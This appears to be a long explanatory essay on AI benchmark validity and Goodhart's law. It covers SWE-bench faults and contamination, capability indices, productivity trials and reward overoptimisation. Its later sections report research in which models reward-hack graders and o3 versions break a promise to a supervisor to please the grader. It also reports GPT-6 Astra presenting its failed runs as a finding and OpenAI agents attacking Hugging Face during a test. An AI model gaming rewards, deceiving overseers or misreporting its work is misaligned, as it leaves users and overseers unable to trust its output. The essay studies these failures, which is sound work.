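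Barres and colleagues call this organisational difficulty. They distinguish it from technical difficulty, which is how hard the task is once someone has supplied the information, the goal and the authority to act. A task can have either without the other. For example, solving a complex engineering problem from a complete specification is technically hard but involves nobody else.

They looked for six organisational features in 522 prominent benchmarks:

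- the task depends on other people's work
- different people hold the relevant information
- somebody else has the authority to decide
- the order or timing of steps matters
- the people involved want different things
- conditions change while the work is under way

Makers claimed any of these features for only 118 of the benchmarks, or 23%. This figure is generous because it counts every such claim, whether or not the makers reported separate results for the feature. The features also tended to appear in simple forms. Authority was usually a written policy that the model had to follow, and scattered information usually meant a set of documents to reconcile. Hardly any of the benchmarks involved working with colleagues.

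Test makers have a good reason to leave colleagues out. If a model fails a task in which the information is scattered and the manager is slow to reply, researchers can't easily tell whether it could have done the calculation. Barres et al. accept that holding these conditions constant is sometimes essential. Colleagues are also hard to simulate well, because test makers usually have language models play them, and nobody has established that these models are valid stand-ins for people.

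Two of the paper's four authors work at Mercor, which could benefit if customers decided they needed new kinds of benchmark. Their count still seems useful, and other researchers could repeat it. It shows only that most of the prominent benchmarks can't be used to judge whether AI models are good or bad at working in organisations.

### When the tests reject correct answers

Faulty grading is a more basic problem, and it can go unnoticed for years even in a popular benchmark. SWE-bench, released in 2023, tests whether models can fix real software problems. Each item comes from a problem report about one of 12 public projects written in Python. The model gets the report and the code as it was before the fix, and has to change the code to solve the problem. Its changes are then run against two sets of tests that it can't see. One set checks that the problem is gone, and the other checks that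 everything else still works.

Some of the tests in SWE-bench were unfair, so in 2024 OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of its problems, with three engineers assigned to each. OpenAI kept 500 and called the result SWE-bench Verified. Developers routinely reported their scores on it when they released new models. In February 2026, OpenAI announced that it had stopped doing so.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its model o3 had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them (about 82).

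The most common fault, found in 35.5% of the audited problems, was a test that required one particular way of writing the solution. One problem asks for a diagram tool to use Python's type hints, which are notes about what kind of data a program expects. The tests load a function called `get_annotation`, but the problem description never mentions that name, so a programmer could solve the problem correctly and still fail because she called her function something else.

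Another 18.8% had tests for things the description left out. In one of these, the original programmer had fixed three bugs at once and the tests check all three, but the description given to the model mentions only one.

OpenAI picked out problems that a strong model found difficult, so the 59.4% is not an estimate for the whole benchmark. The 82 faulty problems are about 16% of the 500, which was enough to spoil comparisons between the best models, whose top score had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. A model that solved every other problem and none of the faulty ones would score 83.6%, which left less than three points of real progress to measure. The same faults would have mattered much less in 2024, when models were still failing plenty of fair problems. A benchmark can therefore become less valid as models improve, even if its questions stay the same.

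A model could also pass an unfair test if it had already seen the answer. OpenAI suspected this when GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of them required a new setting called `edit_only`, which the description didn't explicitly ask for. In its reasoning, GPT-5.2 wrote that the setting had appeared in about version 4.1 of the software.

Researchers call this contamination, meaning that test material has got into a model's training data. To look for more of it, OpenAI had GPT-5 question one model each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. All three reproduced details of some problems or their solutions. Google's Gemini 3 Flash was given little more than one problem's identification number and produced details of the description and the fix, including exact line numbers.

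Unfair tests make models look worse than they are, and contamination makes them look better. There is no reason to expect these errors to cancel out, and they don't affect all models equally. A model that remembers more of the 12 projects could outscore one that is better at fixing unfamiliar code.

OpenAI competes with other developers on benchmarks like this one, so it had a stake in which ones people use. But it published examples that outsiders can check, and Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* also labels the benchmark "Flawed". SWE-bench is probably not unusual. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that in its latest reviews of other benchmarks, Epoch AI verified one, found three flawed, and had too little information to judge another four.

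OpenAI recommended switching to a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, where it found fewer and milder signs of contamination. It also recommended paying experts to write tasks in private and having trained people grade the results, though this costs a lot more.

### Putting many benchmarks on one scale

One way to depend less on any single flawed test is to combine many of them. The Epoch Capabilities Index assumes that each model has a capability C and that each benchmark has a difficulty D and a steepness a. The score that a model should get on a benchmark is

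expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

This is the same kind of curve as the Bradley–Terry formula, with the benchmark in place of the second competitor. If a benchmark has a difficulty of 160 and a steepness of 0.1, a model at 160 should score 50%, a model at 170 should score 73%, and a model at 180 should score 88%. A computer calculates the values of C, D and a that best fit all the known scores. Epoch AI sets the scale by placing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

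The index can compare models that were never tested on the same benchmark. Suppose an old model and a new one have no benchmark in common, but a third model was tested on some of the benchmarks used for each. The third model's scores show how much harder the newer benchmarks are, which gives an estimate of how far apart the other two models are. This also lets the index remain usable when benchmarks saturate.

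Rating models on a single scale assumes that one number can account for a model's performance on everything. Scores on different benchmarks tend to rise together, but this supports the assumption less than it seems to. Children's shoe sizes and vocabularies also rise together, because both increase with age. Similarly, newer models tend to be better than older ones at most things, so comparing models from different years will make it look as though they have a single general ability. Comparing models released around the same time is more informative.

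In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Jaeho Lee calculates separate indices for maths and software engineering. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166 overall and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164. Astra set a record of 170 in maths, but in software engineering it scored 164 to Fable's 167. A software company that chose by the overall index would have picked the model that does worse on software benchmarks.

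The overall score also depends on which benchmarks it includes. If researchers added many maths tests, Astra's lead would probably grow even if neither model changed. A model's score can also change when new results come in, because all the scores are estimated together. Fable 5.1 scored 164 in Lee's comparison and 166 in the October 2026 edition of *The Epoch Brief*.

It is also unclear how much improvement a point on the index represents. *The Epoch Brief* for November (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 set a record with 174 points, eight more than its predecessor had in October. The benchmark scores can't show whether this is as big an improvement as going from 142 to 150.

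To see why, take a benchmark with a steepness of 0.1 and replace each capability C with A = e^(0.1C), and the difficulty D with B = e^(0.1D). The formula becomes

expected score = A / (A + B)

The new scale predicts the same scores as the old one. But three models at 150, 160 and 170, evenly spaced on the old scale, are now in the ratio 1 to 2.7 to 7.4, so the second gap is 2.7 times as large as the first. Progress that is steady on the old scale therefore accelerates on the new one. This gives mathematical support to Lewis's objection that general capability has no unit like a degree of temperature.

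The index is still useful for predicting how a model will do on a benchmark it has not been tested on, since the prediction is the same on either scale. But the shape of the line depends on the scale, which is a problem when people use that shape to argue that progress is speeding up or slowing down. METR's time horizon, which is measured in hours of human work, only partly avoids this problem.

### Comparing the index with real work

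Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (February 2026) calls complex benchmarks a fundamentally flawed way of predicting when AI will be able to do people's jobs. Its main example is GDPval, even though hundreds of experts helped make that benchmark's tasks realistic. Epoch's Anson Ho instead gave AI models tasks from his own job, and the models failed all of them.

Epoch then extended the idea to more of its staff's work. In the October 2026 round, six models attempted 11 tasks, including designing graphics, planning research projects and writing short research articles. The models had to find the relevant background and use the right tools, much as an employee would. Epoch scored the results against the same criteria it would apply to its employees' work. A score of 100% meant Epoch would be happy to hand the task over to AI.

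Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, both averaged 65%. They warn against reading this as evidence that AI can do 65% of the work, because models may be meeting the easier criteria. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other AI models but allowed them too little text to work with, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. A report like that might earn points for running the experiment and presenting the data clearly, yet be worse than useless to a reader who believed it.

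Epoch tested six newer models in November. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of them met the standard for employees on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra were roughly level at the top of the index, but Astra averaged 65% on Epoch's work, 17 points less than Fable. In research tasks, models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to identify the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

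Based on the index, the two models should have done about equally well. OpenAI's model also averaged the same as its predecessor had in October, even though it was higher on the index. If the two rounds are comparable, the improvement on the benchmarks made no difference to this kind of work.

This result is tentative because the October round had only 11 tasks. If they all counted equally, a lead of about 60 points on just three of them would produce an average gap of 17. All the tasks also came from one AI research organisation, so tasks from a law firm or a hospital might show a smaller gap or the opposite order.

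Epoch's choice of tasks also makes AI look somewhat less useful than it is. Epoch removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and it now uses AI for part of its chart-making. If Epoch drops tasks once models can do them, models will keep failing most of the remaining tasks. Two Claude models also came close to succeeding at another task in November, when they analysed a data centre as well as a contractor would, though not as well as an employee.

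### Does a high-scoring model help people?

Epoch's test still measured models working alone. People often want to know how much more a person can do with a model's help, and a randomised trial can measure this directly. Researchers randomly choose who gets to use AI, or for which tasks, so the two groups should otherwise be similar on average.

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* reports an experiment that METR ran in early 2025. Sixteen developers listed 246 real tasks, typically about two hours long, from large software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each task. When they could, they mostly used Cursor, a code editor, with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

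The developers predicted that AI would cut the time they needed by 24%, but tasks took 19% longer with AI (95% confidence interval roughly 2% to 39%). After the trial, they still estimated that AI had made them 20% faster.

The models' coding scores may still have been right. Benchmark problems usually come with a self-contained description and a set of tests to pass. These developers also had to meet their projects' standards for style and documentation, and they knew the code so well that explaining a change to a model could take longer than making it. They accepted fewer than 44% of the model's suggestions, so they spent a lot of time reading code they then threw away. A newcomer to the same project might have benefited much more.

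METR began a second trial later in 2025 with newer tools. Returning developers from the first trial were an estimated 18% faster with AI, with an interval from 38% faster to 9% slower. New recruits were an estimated 4% faster, with an interval from 15% faster to 9% slower. METR thinks these figures probably understate the benefit, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% said they had held back some tasks to avoid doing them without AI.

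Suppose a developer has ten tasks of equal length. AI halves the time for four of them and makes no difference to the other six, so it saves her 20% of her time overall. If she keeps those four tasks out of the trial, the researchers will find that AI saves her no time.

The 19% slowdown is a poor guide to current tools because public models had time horizons of about an hour in early 2025, compared with up to 27 hours on METR's newer tasks. The developers' mistake about their own speed seems more likely to persist with newer tools. Their estimates were wrong by almost 40 percentage points, and better models don't make people better at judging how long a task would have taken without help. Workers' survey estimates of how much time AI saves them therefore still need checking against measured times in 2026.

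A trial in biology found another gap between scores and practical help. Language models were doing well on written tests about laboratory work, which raised fears that they could help an untrained person make a dangerous virus. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) tested this with 153 novices in a laboratory between June and August 2025. About half could use language models and the internet, and the rest only the internet. Both groups attempted five tasks that together resembled the process of producing a virus from its genetic code.

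About four people (5.2%) in the group with AI completed the core set of tasks, which was the main outcome, compared with about five (6.6%) in the group without it. The difference was well within what chance would produce. People with AI succeeded more often in four of the five individual tasks, most clearly in growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%), but none of those differences was statistically significant either.

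The trial is decent evidence that mid-2025 models did not turn most novices into competent virologists, but much weaker evidence that they gave no help. So few people finished that the trial would probably have missed an effect even if AI had doubled the completion rate. When the researchers pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62 times.

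Models have improved a lot since the summer of 2025, and users have had more practice with them, so the trial can't establish that the models of late 2026 are safe. A newer model's better score on written questions about a procedure doesn't show whether it could help a beginner who has contaminated her cells and doesn't know it. She may not think to mention what went wrong, so the model may need to find out by asking her. Researchers would need to run the trial again, but each trial takes months, and developers will probably have released another model by then.

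### When a flawed score is good enough

A person choosing between two models may not need an accurate score. If unfair tests lower every model's score by about 16 points, the percentages will be wrong but the better model will still come first. Hardt defends benchmarks in this way, arguing that rankings carry over between datasets even when scores do not. This argument could justify using many of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues criticise, because a model that does better on invented tasks may usually do better on real ones too.

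The defence works only if a benchmark's flaws affect all the models about equally. Mercor made its own extension of GDPval and kept the new tasks from the public, so that developers could not train on them. It published these results for five models:

| Model | Original GDPval | Mercor's extension |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 78.6% | 65.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 85.6% | 62.9% |
| Grok 4.6 | 86.0% | 61.8% |
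| Claude Opus 4.8 | 84.5% | 58.9% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 85.2% | 57.8% |

Fable 5 went from last to first because its score fell 13 points on the new tasks, while the others' scores fell between 23 and 27. The other models' training may have prepared them more closely for the public tasks, or Mercor's tasks may happen to suit Fable 5. Mercor has an interest in showing that its private benchmark reveals something the public one doesn't, but Fable 5 also scored well ahead of Opus 4.8 on the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index.

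The table makes rankings look less reliable than they generally are. On the original benchmark, the other four models were within 1.5 points of each other, so their order meant very little. All five are strong, recent models. If Mercor had included one from 2023, both versions would almost certainly have ranked it last. Rankings are most reliable when models are far apart, but customers mostly want help choosing between the few best ones.

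Some decisions depend on whether a model is good enough, which even a perfect ranking does not show, because the best of five models may still be too unreliable to use. Epoch handed part of its chart-making to Fable 5.1 after seeing that it usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try. The model's leaderboard position could not have shown this.

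## Why can a good measure fail once it is optimised?

A measure can be accurate at first and become misleading once people optimise for it. Suppose a company notices that customers prefer its chatbot's longer answers because they contain more useful detail. If the company then trains the chatbot to write longer answers, the chatbot may add padding instead of detail, and length will stop being a good sign of quality. This is an example of Goodhart's law. Such failures have several causes, which differ in how much harm they do and in what a developer can do about them.

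### Where the law comes from

In 1975, Charles Goodhart, a British economist who advised the Bank of England, concluded that any statistical pattern will "tend to collapse" when policymakers use it for control. Policymakers had hoped to control the growth of money using its past relationship with interest rates, but the relationship broke down when they relied on it.

The American psychologist Donald Campbell made a similar point about social statistics, arguably before Goodhart did. He warned that the more people use a number to make decisions, the more others will be tempted to corrupt it, and the more it will distort the work it is supposed to monitor. In his best-known example, school tests can be a good guide to what pupils have learned under normal teaching, but a much worse one when teachers prepare pupils mainly for the test.

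Most people quote the wording of the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, who wrote in 1997 about audits of British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." This is easier to remember than Goodhart's sentence, but it drops the word "tend", and taken literally it is false. For example, GSM8K had been a target for years, yet the leading models did about as well on the new problems that Zhang and colleagues wrote as on the original ones.

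### Four ways a proxy can fail

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, divide these failures into four kinds.

In regressional Goodhart, the proxy contains some noise, so anyone who selects for a high score also selects for luck. A developer who saves 50 versions of a model and keeps the one with the best benchmark score will probably keep a version that is both good and lucky on that benchmark.

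In extremal Goodhart, the proxy works in ordinary cases, but optimisation leads to unusual ones where it fails. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a wind gauge that reads too low in winds stronger than its makers designed it for. A formula that predicts damage from its readings might work well until a hurricane. Similarly, a preference model learns from comparisons between mostly ordinary answers. Training against it can produce answers unlike any that people compared, and its scores for those answers are little better than guesses. *Embedded Agency* (2019) points out that this failure is harder to anticipate than noise because it can happen suddenly.

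Causal Goodhart happens when a proxy is correlated with the goal, but changing the proxy doesn't change the goal. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives answer length as an example. Informative answers tend to be both longer and better, so a preference model may learn to reward length, but making an answer longer doesn't make it more informative.

Adversarial Goodhart, the kind that Campbell's warning fits best, requires a person or system that has a different goal and responds to the proxy. According to a possibly untrue story, the British authorities in colonial India offered a reward for dead cobras, and people began breeding cobras to collect it. A company does something similar when it picks the prompts that make its own model look best, as does a model whose answers contain hidden instructions to the judge.

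The same symptom can have different causes. If a chatbot's answers become too long, the preference model may be scoring answers higher just for being longer, or it may be accurate for answers of up to 500 words but have had none of 3,000 words in its training data. Training it on people's comparisons of very long answers would fix the second problem. It would help less with the first, unless the comparisons included long answers that add nothing to shorter ones.

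### How much of a high score is real?

Regressional Goodhart is simple enough to calculate. Suppose a developer has many candidate models, each with a true value V, and a benchmark gives each one a score

P = V + N

where N is noise. Measure V and P from their averages, so that an average model has V = 0. Assume that V and N are independent, that both follow normal distributions (bell curves), and that N averages zero. The best estimate of V for a model that scores p is then

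E[V | P = p] = p × cov(V, P) / var(P)

The covariance, cov(V, P), measures how much V and P vary together. Because the noise has nothing to do with the value, cov(V, P) is just var(V). The variances of independent quantities add up, so var(P) = var(V) + var(N). Therefore

E[V | P = p] = p × var(V) / (var(V) + var(N))

If the value and the noise have equal variances, half of any apparent gain is real. A model that scores 10 points above average is probably about 5 points better than average. If the noise has three times the variance of the value, only a quarter of the gain is real.

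Selecting the highest-scoring candidate still helps, however many candidates the developer compares. Suppose V and N each have a standard deviation of 1. The best score among 1,000 candidates will average about 4.6, and the winner's true value will average about 2.3. Among a million candidates, these averages rise to 6.9 and 3.4. The developer will be disappointed if she expected a true value of 6.9, but she can still expect a better model than she would have found among 1,000 candidates.

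*Embedded Agency* calls this the easiest kind of Goodhart to beat, because a selector can discount each score by the right fraction. When candidates take tests with different amounts of noise, the discount can also make a lower-scoring candidate the better choice. Suppose model A scores 10 points above average on a short test whose noise has the same variance as the true values. Its expected true value is then 5 points above average. Model B scores 8 points above average on a longer test with a quarter of that noise variance, so its expected true value is 8 / 1.25 = 6.4 points above average.

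The calculation depends heavily on its assumptions. It assumes independence, which fails if some models trained on the test questions, because their errors all go in one direction and tend to be largest for the developers who tried hardest. It also assumes that errors follow a normal distribution, which makes very large errors extremely rare.

### When a few errors are enormous

A distribution has a heavy tail if extreme results are much more common than in a bell curve. Suppose V is still normal with a standard deviation of 1, but the chance that the noise exceeds x is about 1/x² when x is large. About one candidate in 100 then has an error above 10, while fewer than one in 10²³ has a true value above 10. So a candidate that scores 10 almost certainly does so because of a huge error, and the developer learns very little about V from its score.

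Under these assumptions, the expected true value is about 0.3 for a candidate that scores 10 and only about 0.03 for one that scores 100. If the noise were normal with the same variance as the value, the expected true values would be 5 and 50. A developer who picks the highest-scoring of ten candidates may well get a real improvement, but one who picks the highest-scoring of a million will get a candidate barely better than a random one.

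El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, proved that the effect of optimising a measure depends critically on the tail of the distribution of the gap between the measure and the goal. They distinguish a weak Goodhart's law, under which optimising the measure too far is useless for the goal, from a strong one, under which it harms the goal. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) extends this kind of analysis to cases where the gap and the goal are not independent.

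Real preference models may not have such heavy-tailed errors. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studied the common safeguard of penalising a model for moving far from its original behaviour. It proved that with heavy-tailed errors, a model can earn an extremely high reward while staying close to that behaviour and becoming no more useful. But the errors looked light-tailed in the preference models it examined. This is reassuring about those models, though other sources of reward may have heavier-tailed errors.

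Many rewards can't have enormous errors because they are capped. A program either passes its tests or doesn't, so its score never goes above 100%. The harm then depends on what share of the perfect scores are mistakes. Suppose 1% of a model's attempts solve a problem properly and another 1% pass because of a bug in the tests. Half of the attempts that training rewards are then wrong. If only 0.01% of attempts solve a harder problem and 1% still pass because of the bug, about 99% of the rewarded attempts are wrong. The same flawed test therefore does much more damage on hard problems, and on an impossible problem every rewarded attempt is wrong.

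### Goals that the measure leaves out

A proxy can also fail without any errors. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991), the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom considered workers with several tasks, only some of which an employer can measure. Teachers, the standard example, are supposed to raise test scores and make pupils curious, but nobody has a good test of curiosity.

Suppose a teacher has ten hours a week to divide between test practice and other teaching. On a fixed salary she might spend five on each, because she wants to do the job well and doesn't mind which part she does. A bonus for test scores gives her a reason to spend more time on test practice. Even if the test is perfectly accurate and the pupils do better on it, they get less of the other teaching. Holmström and Milgrom showed that if the unmeasured work is essential, the best contract can be a fixed wage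 with no bonus.

This result depends on the tasks competing for the same attention, and on the worker doing some of the unmeasured work without extra pay. If the teacher would otherwise do no work, a bonus may still help. If curious pupils also learn maths faster, a bonus for maths scores could make her encourage curiosity too. An employer can sometimes avoid the conflict by giving the work that is easy to measure to one person and the rest to someone else.

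Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020) developed a similar idea for AI in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. In their model, people care about many attributes of the world, but the objective they give the AI includes only some. All the attributes draw on limited resources. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell found conditions under which an AI that keeps optimising the incomplete objective makes people worse off without limit.

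Suppose, for example, that people care about two things, a and b, and their welfare is ln a + ln b, so each extra unit of either adds less welfare than the one before. There are 10 units of resources. At first, 2 go to a, 5 go to b and 3 go unused. The AI's objective includes only a.

| a | b | Welfare |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 2.30 |
| 5 | 5 | 3.22 |
| 9 | 1 | 2.20 |
| 9.99 | 0.01 | −2.30 |

Welfare rises at first because the AI uses spare resources. Once those run out, it can increase *a* only by taking from *b*, and the last step does enormous damage for a gain of less than one unit of *a*. Anyone who evaluated the AI early on would have seen the proxy and welfare rise together and might have concluded that the proxy was good.

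The damage is much smaller if something, such as a law or a second check, stops the omitted attribute from falling. There may be no damage if the AI finds a way to produce the measured attribute with fewer resources. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest keeping the omitted attributes unchanged, or letting people revise the objective as they see what happens. The first option is difficult when nobody knows which attributes are missing.

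Making a language model more likely to take one action makes it less likely to take the alternatives. For example, an agent that can't finish a task within the rules can either break the rules or report that it failed. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) describes a training environment in which an automatic scorer checks only whether the agent completed the task. The scorer rewards completion the same way in every situation, including those in which a person would have wanted the agent to stop.

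### What happened when researchers optimised a grader

To observe overoptimisation, researchers need to know the true quality of every answer, which usually means asking many people. Gao and colleagues avoided this in 2022 by replacing the people with a large preference model, which they called the gold model. They used it to compare pairs of answers and trained smaller preference models on the results. They then optimised a language model against the smaller models and kept scoring its answers with the gold model.

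The small models' scores kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. Let d be the distance between the language model's original behaviour and its optimised behaviour. (It is the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ.) When they chose the best of many answers, the gold score closely followed

gold score = d(α − βd)

where α describes how quickly quality improves at first and β how quickly overoptimisation eats into the gain. If α = 1 and β = 0.25, the gold score peaks at 1 when d = 2, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 150 answers. At d = 3, or the best of about 22,000, it has dropped to 0.75. For reinforcement learning they found a slightly different curve, d(α − β log d), that also rises and then falls. Larger preference models and more training comparisons gave a higher peak.

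The verifier that Cobbe and colleagues trained for GSM8K had shown the same pattern. However, the gold model used by Gao and colleagues was only a stand-in for people. They also did not expect their curves to capture adversarial Goodhart, because their models weren't capable enough to manipulate the proxy deliberately. They warned that the curves might stop holding once models could do this.

Later models did learn to exploit their graders. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* (2026) trained language models in four games that each had a loophole, such as a proxy metric the model could raise without doing the task. The models often learned to use the loopholes without being told to look for them. Raising the reward in ways that don't serve the goal it stands for is called reward hacking. A model can do this without understanding anything about rewards. For example, it could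 learn to skip difficult tests because attempts that skipped them happened to score well.

### Models that side with the grader

More worryingly, training could produce a model that infers what its grader will reward and does that. Such a model would be hard to detect because, whenever the grader rewards what the developers intended, it would behave exactly like a model that follows their intentions.

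In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) found a way to test whether a model follows its grader's preferences or its users'. They trained two copies of a model, each on thousands of made-up documents such as news articles and company memos. One copy's documents described a world in which the grader rewards single quotation marks in code and users prefer double ones. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. If each copy uses the quotation marks its grader supposedly rewards, the model is following the grader's preferences.

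Changing only the grader's preference would not have worked, because in early trials, models that learned what one party wanted often assumed the others wanted it too. A model that switched to single quotation marks might therefore have been trying to please its users. Højmark and colleagues also tested the method on models they had trained to please a particular party. The method usually identified the right party, but it sometimes failed for the model trained to please users.

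They then applied it to four versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, later versions sided with the grader more than earlier ones. The increase was clear on two of the four main evaluations, but results were mixed on the other two. Results changed comparatively little when the conflict was instead between users, OpenAI's leadership and European law, which suggests that the later versions hadn't just become better at remembering the documents.

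Another experiment was about honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain tool, and then found that it needed the tool to finish its task. These are the rates at which it broke the promise:

| Version of o3 | Grader said to reward finishing the task | Grader said to reward honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The difference grew from 16 percentage points to 78. In both cases the documents said that OpenAI's leadership wanted the opposite of what the grader rewarded. In one example of its reasoning, the late version wrote that leadership treats a broken promise as a failure and that the grader would run tests, then decided to make the promise and break it.

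These versions of o3 differ from the one OpenAI released, and the result can't show how common such behaviour is in ordinary use. But there are signs of it in newer models. Højmark and colleagues cite a report by Anthropic, which monitored Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity and found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned grading.

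### Why reward-seeking might spread

During training, a habit becomes more common if attempts that use it score better than attempts that don't. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) borrows a formula from population genetics to predict how quickly this happens:

Δθ = κη × π × Ā

Here Δθ is how strongly one batch of training reinforces a behaviour, π is how common the behaviour already is, Ā is its average advantage under the reward, and κη is a constant for the training method. A behaviour that appears in 20% of attempts and has an advantage of 0.1 is reinforced as much as one that appears in 2% and has an advantage of 1. A behaviour with a very large advantage can therefore stay rare for a long time if the model almost never produces it.

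Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues, 2026) develops a more general framework for measuring such pressures and tests it on several kinds of training. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, such as working out what the grader checks.

Suppose a developer can run 10,000 attempts. If she spreads them evenly over ten tasks, a trick that works on only one task can earn rewards in at most 1,000 attempts. With 1,000 tasks, that number falls to ten, but the habit of thinking about the grader can earn rewards in all 10,000. This is awkward for developers because adding more varied tasks is a standard way to stop a model from relying on narrow tricks.

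An earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, reaches a similar conclusion but requires some strong assumptions. One is that getting better at a task without thinking about the grader doesn't make a model any better at the task when it does think about the grader. One commenter objected that arithmetic also helps in many environments and has nothing to do with reward-seeking. Varied training should therefore favour good general skills as well as bad general strategies, and the theory doesn't predict which will dominate. Another commenter wanted the toy model to include the effort of learning to seek reward, since an AI model may do better to put that effort into improving at the task.

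Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* says it is far from certain that models will develop such motives. One reason is inoculation prompting, in which developers tell the model during training that exploiting the grader is acceptable. A model that cheats is then doing what its developers asked, so it has less opportunity to learn to disobey them. Højmark and colleagues consider this a partial solution because models trained this way can still generalise badly.

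### Does narrow training distort intelligence?

The economist Daron Acemoglu (2026) argues in *Narrow Metrics Teach AI Agents to Cheat, Hack, and Flatter* that imperfect metrics are producing "distorted intelligence". He says reinforcement learning relentlessly optimises for measures such as user approval, benchmark scores and the completion of simple tasks, which leads to cheating, overconfidence and flattery. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, describes the attack as an extended version of reward hacking.

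Acemoglu suspects the cause is that companies keep adjusting the same general model for one specific task after another. Each time, the model may overfit to the new metric, gaining an ability but getting worse in some other, unpredictable way. He says the models are too opaque for anyone to be sure.

The claim that narrow metrics encourage cheating has good support, including the experiments with loopholes and with o3. Narrow metrics also encourage flattery, as OpenAI found when an update to GPT-4o made it too eager to agree with its users. The evidence about wider damage is more mixed. Højmark and colleagues found support for Acemoglu's view when they tested a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that other researchers had trained to cheat on tests. On a harmless choice between two ways of writing a list in code, this version shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 86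 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model. In a second pair of models, based on Kimi K2.5, the shift rose only from 2 points to 15.

But training on a specific reward can also improve a model's behaviour elsewhere. Bhattarai and colleagues' model, trained on scientific rubrics, got better at unrelated reasoning tests. OpenAI reported that rewarding traits such as truthfulness in realistic scenarios made a model behave better on a wide range of alignment tests. *Beneficial Trait RL* (Samyani and Jozdien, 2026) reproduced OpenAI's main results with one small open model but got much weaker results with others, possibly because its training data wasn't good enough or the newer models had less room to improve.

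"Overfitting" may also be the wrong word for the most serious cases. An overfitted model learns something that works on its training tasks but fails elsewhere, whereas reward-seeking seems more dangerous because it works on so many tasks that a model can apply it to new ones. If van der Weij and colleagues are right, more varied training could reduce overfitting while increasing reward-seeking.

As remedies, Acemoglu proposes simpler metrics that are harder to game, and models that stay within a clearly defined field such as legal work. A separate legal model could still learn to write for its grader, but the habit would not spread to a model that writes security software. Simpler metrics are riskier because, although they have fewer loopholes, they leave out more. The results on omitted goals suggest that a model could satisfy such a metric perfectly while neglecting everything else.

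### Stopping early

If quality rises and then falls, a developer can stop training near the peak. The proxy score keeps rising past that point, so the developer needs another way to judge quality. A company might train against a cheap preference model, pay experts to rate a sample of answers every week, and stop when their ratings level off.

Many developers instead penalise the model for moving away from its original behaviour. Gao and colleagues found that this worked much like stopping early. It limited how far the model moved, but at any given distance the gold score was no better than without the penalty.

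Another approach is to pick from among the high-scoring candidates instead of always taking the top one. *Embedded Agency* observes that typical outputs avoid extremal Goodhart, so a system could pick at random from, say, the top 1% of ordinary answers. If one in a million ordinary answers is disastrous, at most one in 10,000 of the chosen answers will be, because disasters would become only 100 times as common even if all of them scored in the top 1%. This guarantee depends on disasters being rare among ordinary answers. The approach also gives up any gains from optimising further, which would be hard for a company trying to build the best model to accept.

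### Using several measures

Combining measures reduces noise if their errors are independent. With a single measure whose noise and value have equal variances, half of an apparent gain is real. Averaging four independent measures of this kind cuts the noise variance to a quarter, so 1 / 1.25 = 80% of the gain is real. But if half of the noise variance is common to all the measures, adding more of them cannot raise the real share above 1 / 1.5, or about 67%.

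*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste et al., 2023) trained several preference models and lowered an answer's score when they disagreed about it. This almost eliminated overoptimisation in experiments that picked the highest-scoring of many answers. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein et al., 2023) found that groups of preference models reduced reward hacking but didn't eliminate it, because all the models in a group sometimes made the same mistake. For example, if every model learned from people who like confident answers, adding more models won't reveal that a confident answer is wrong.

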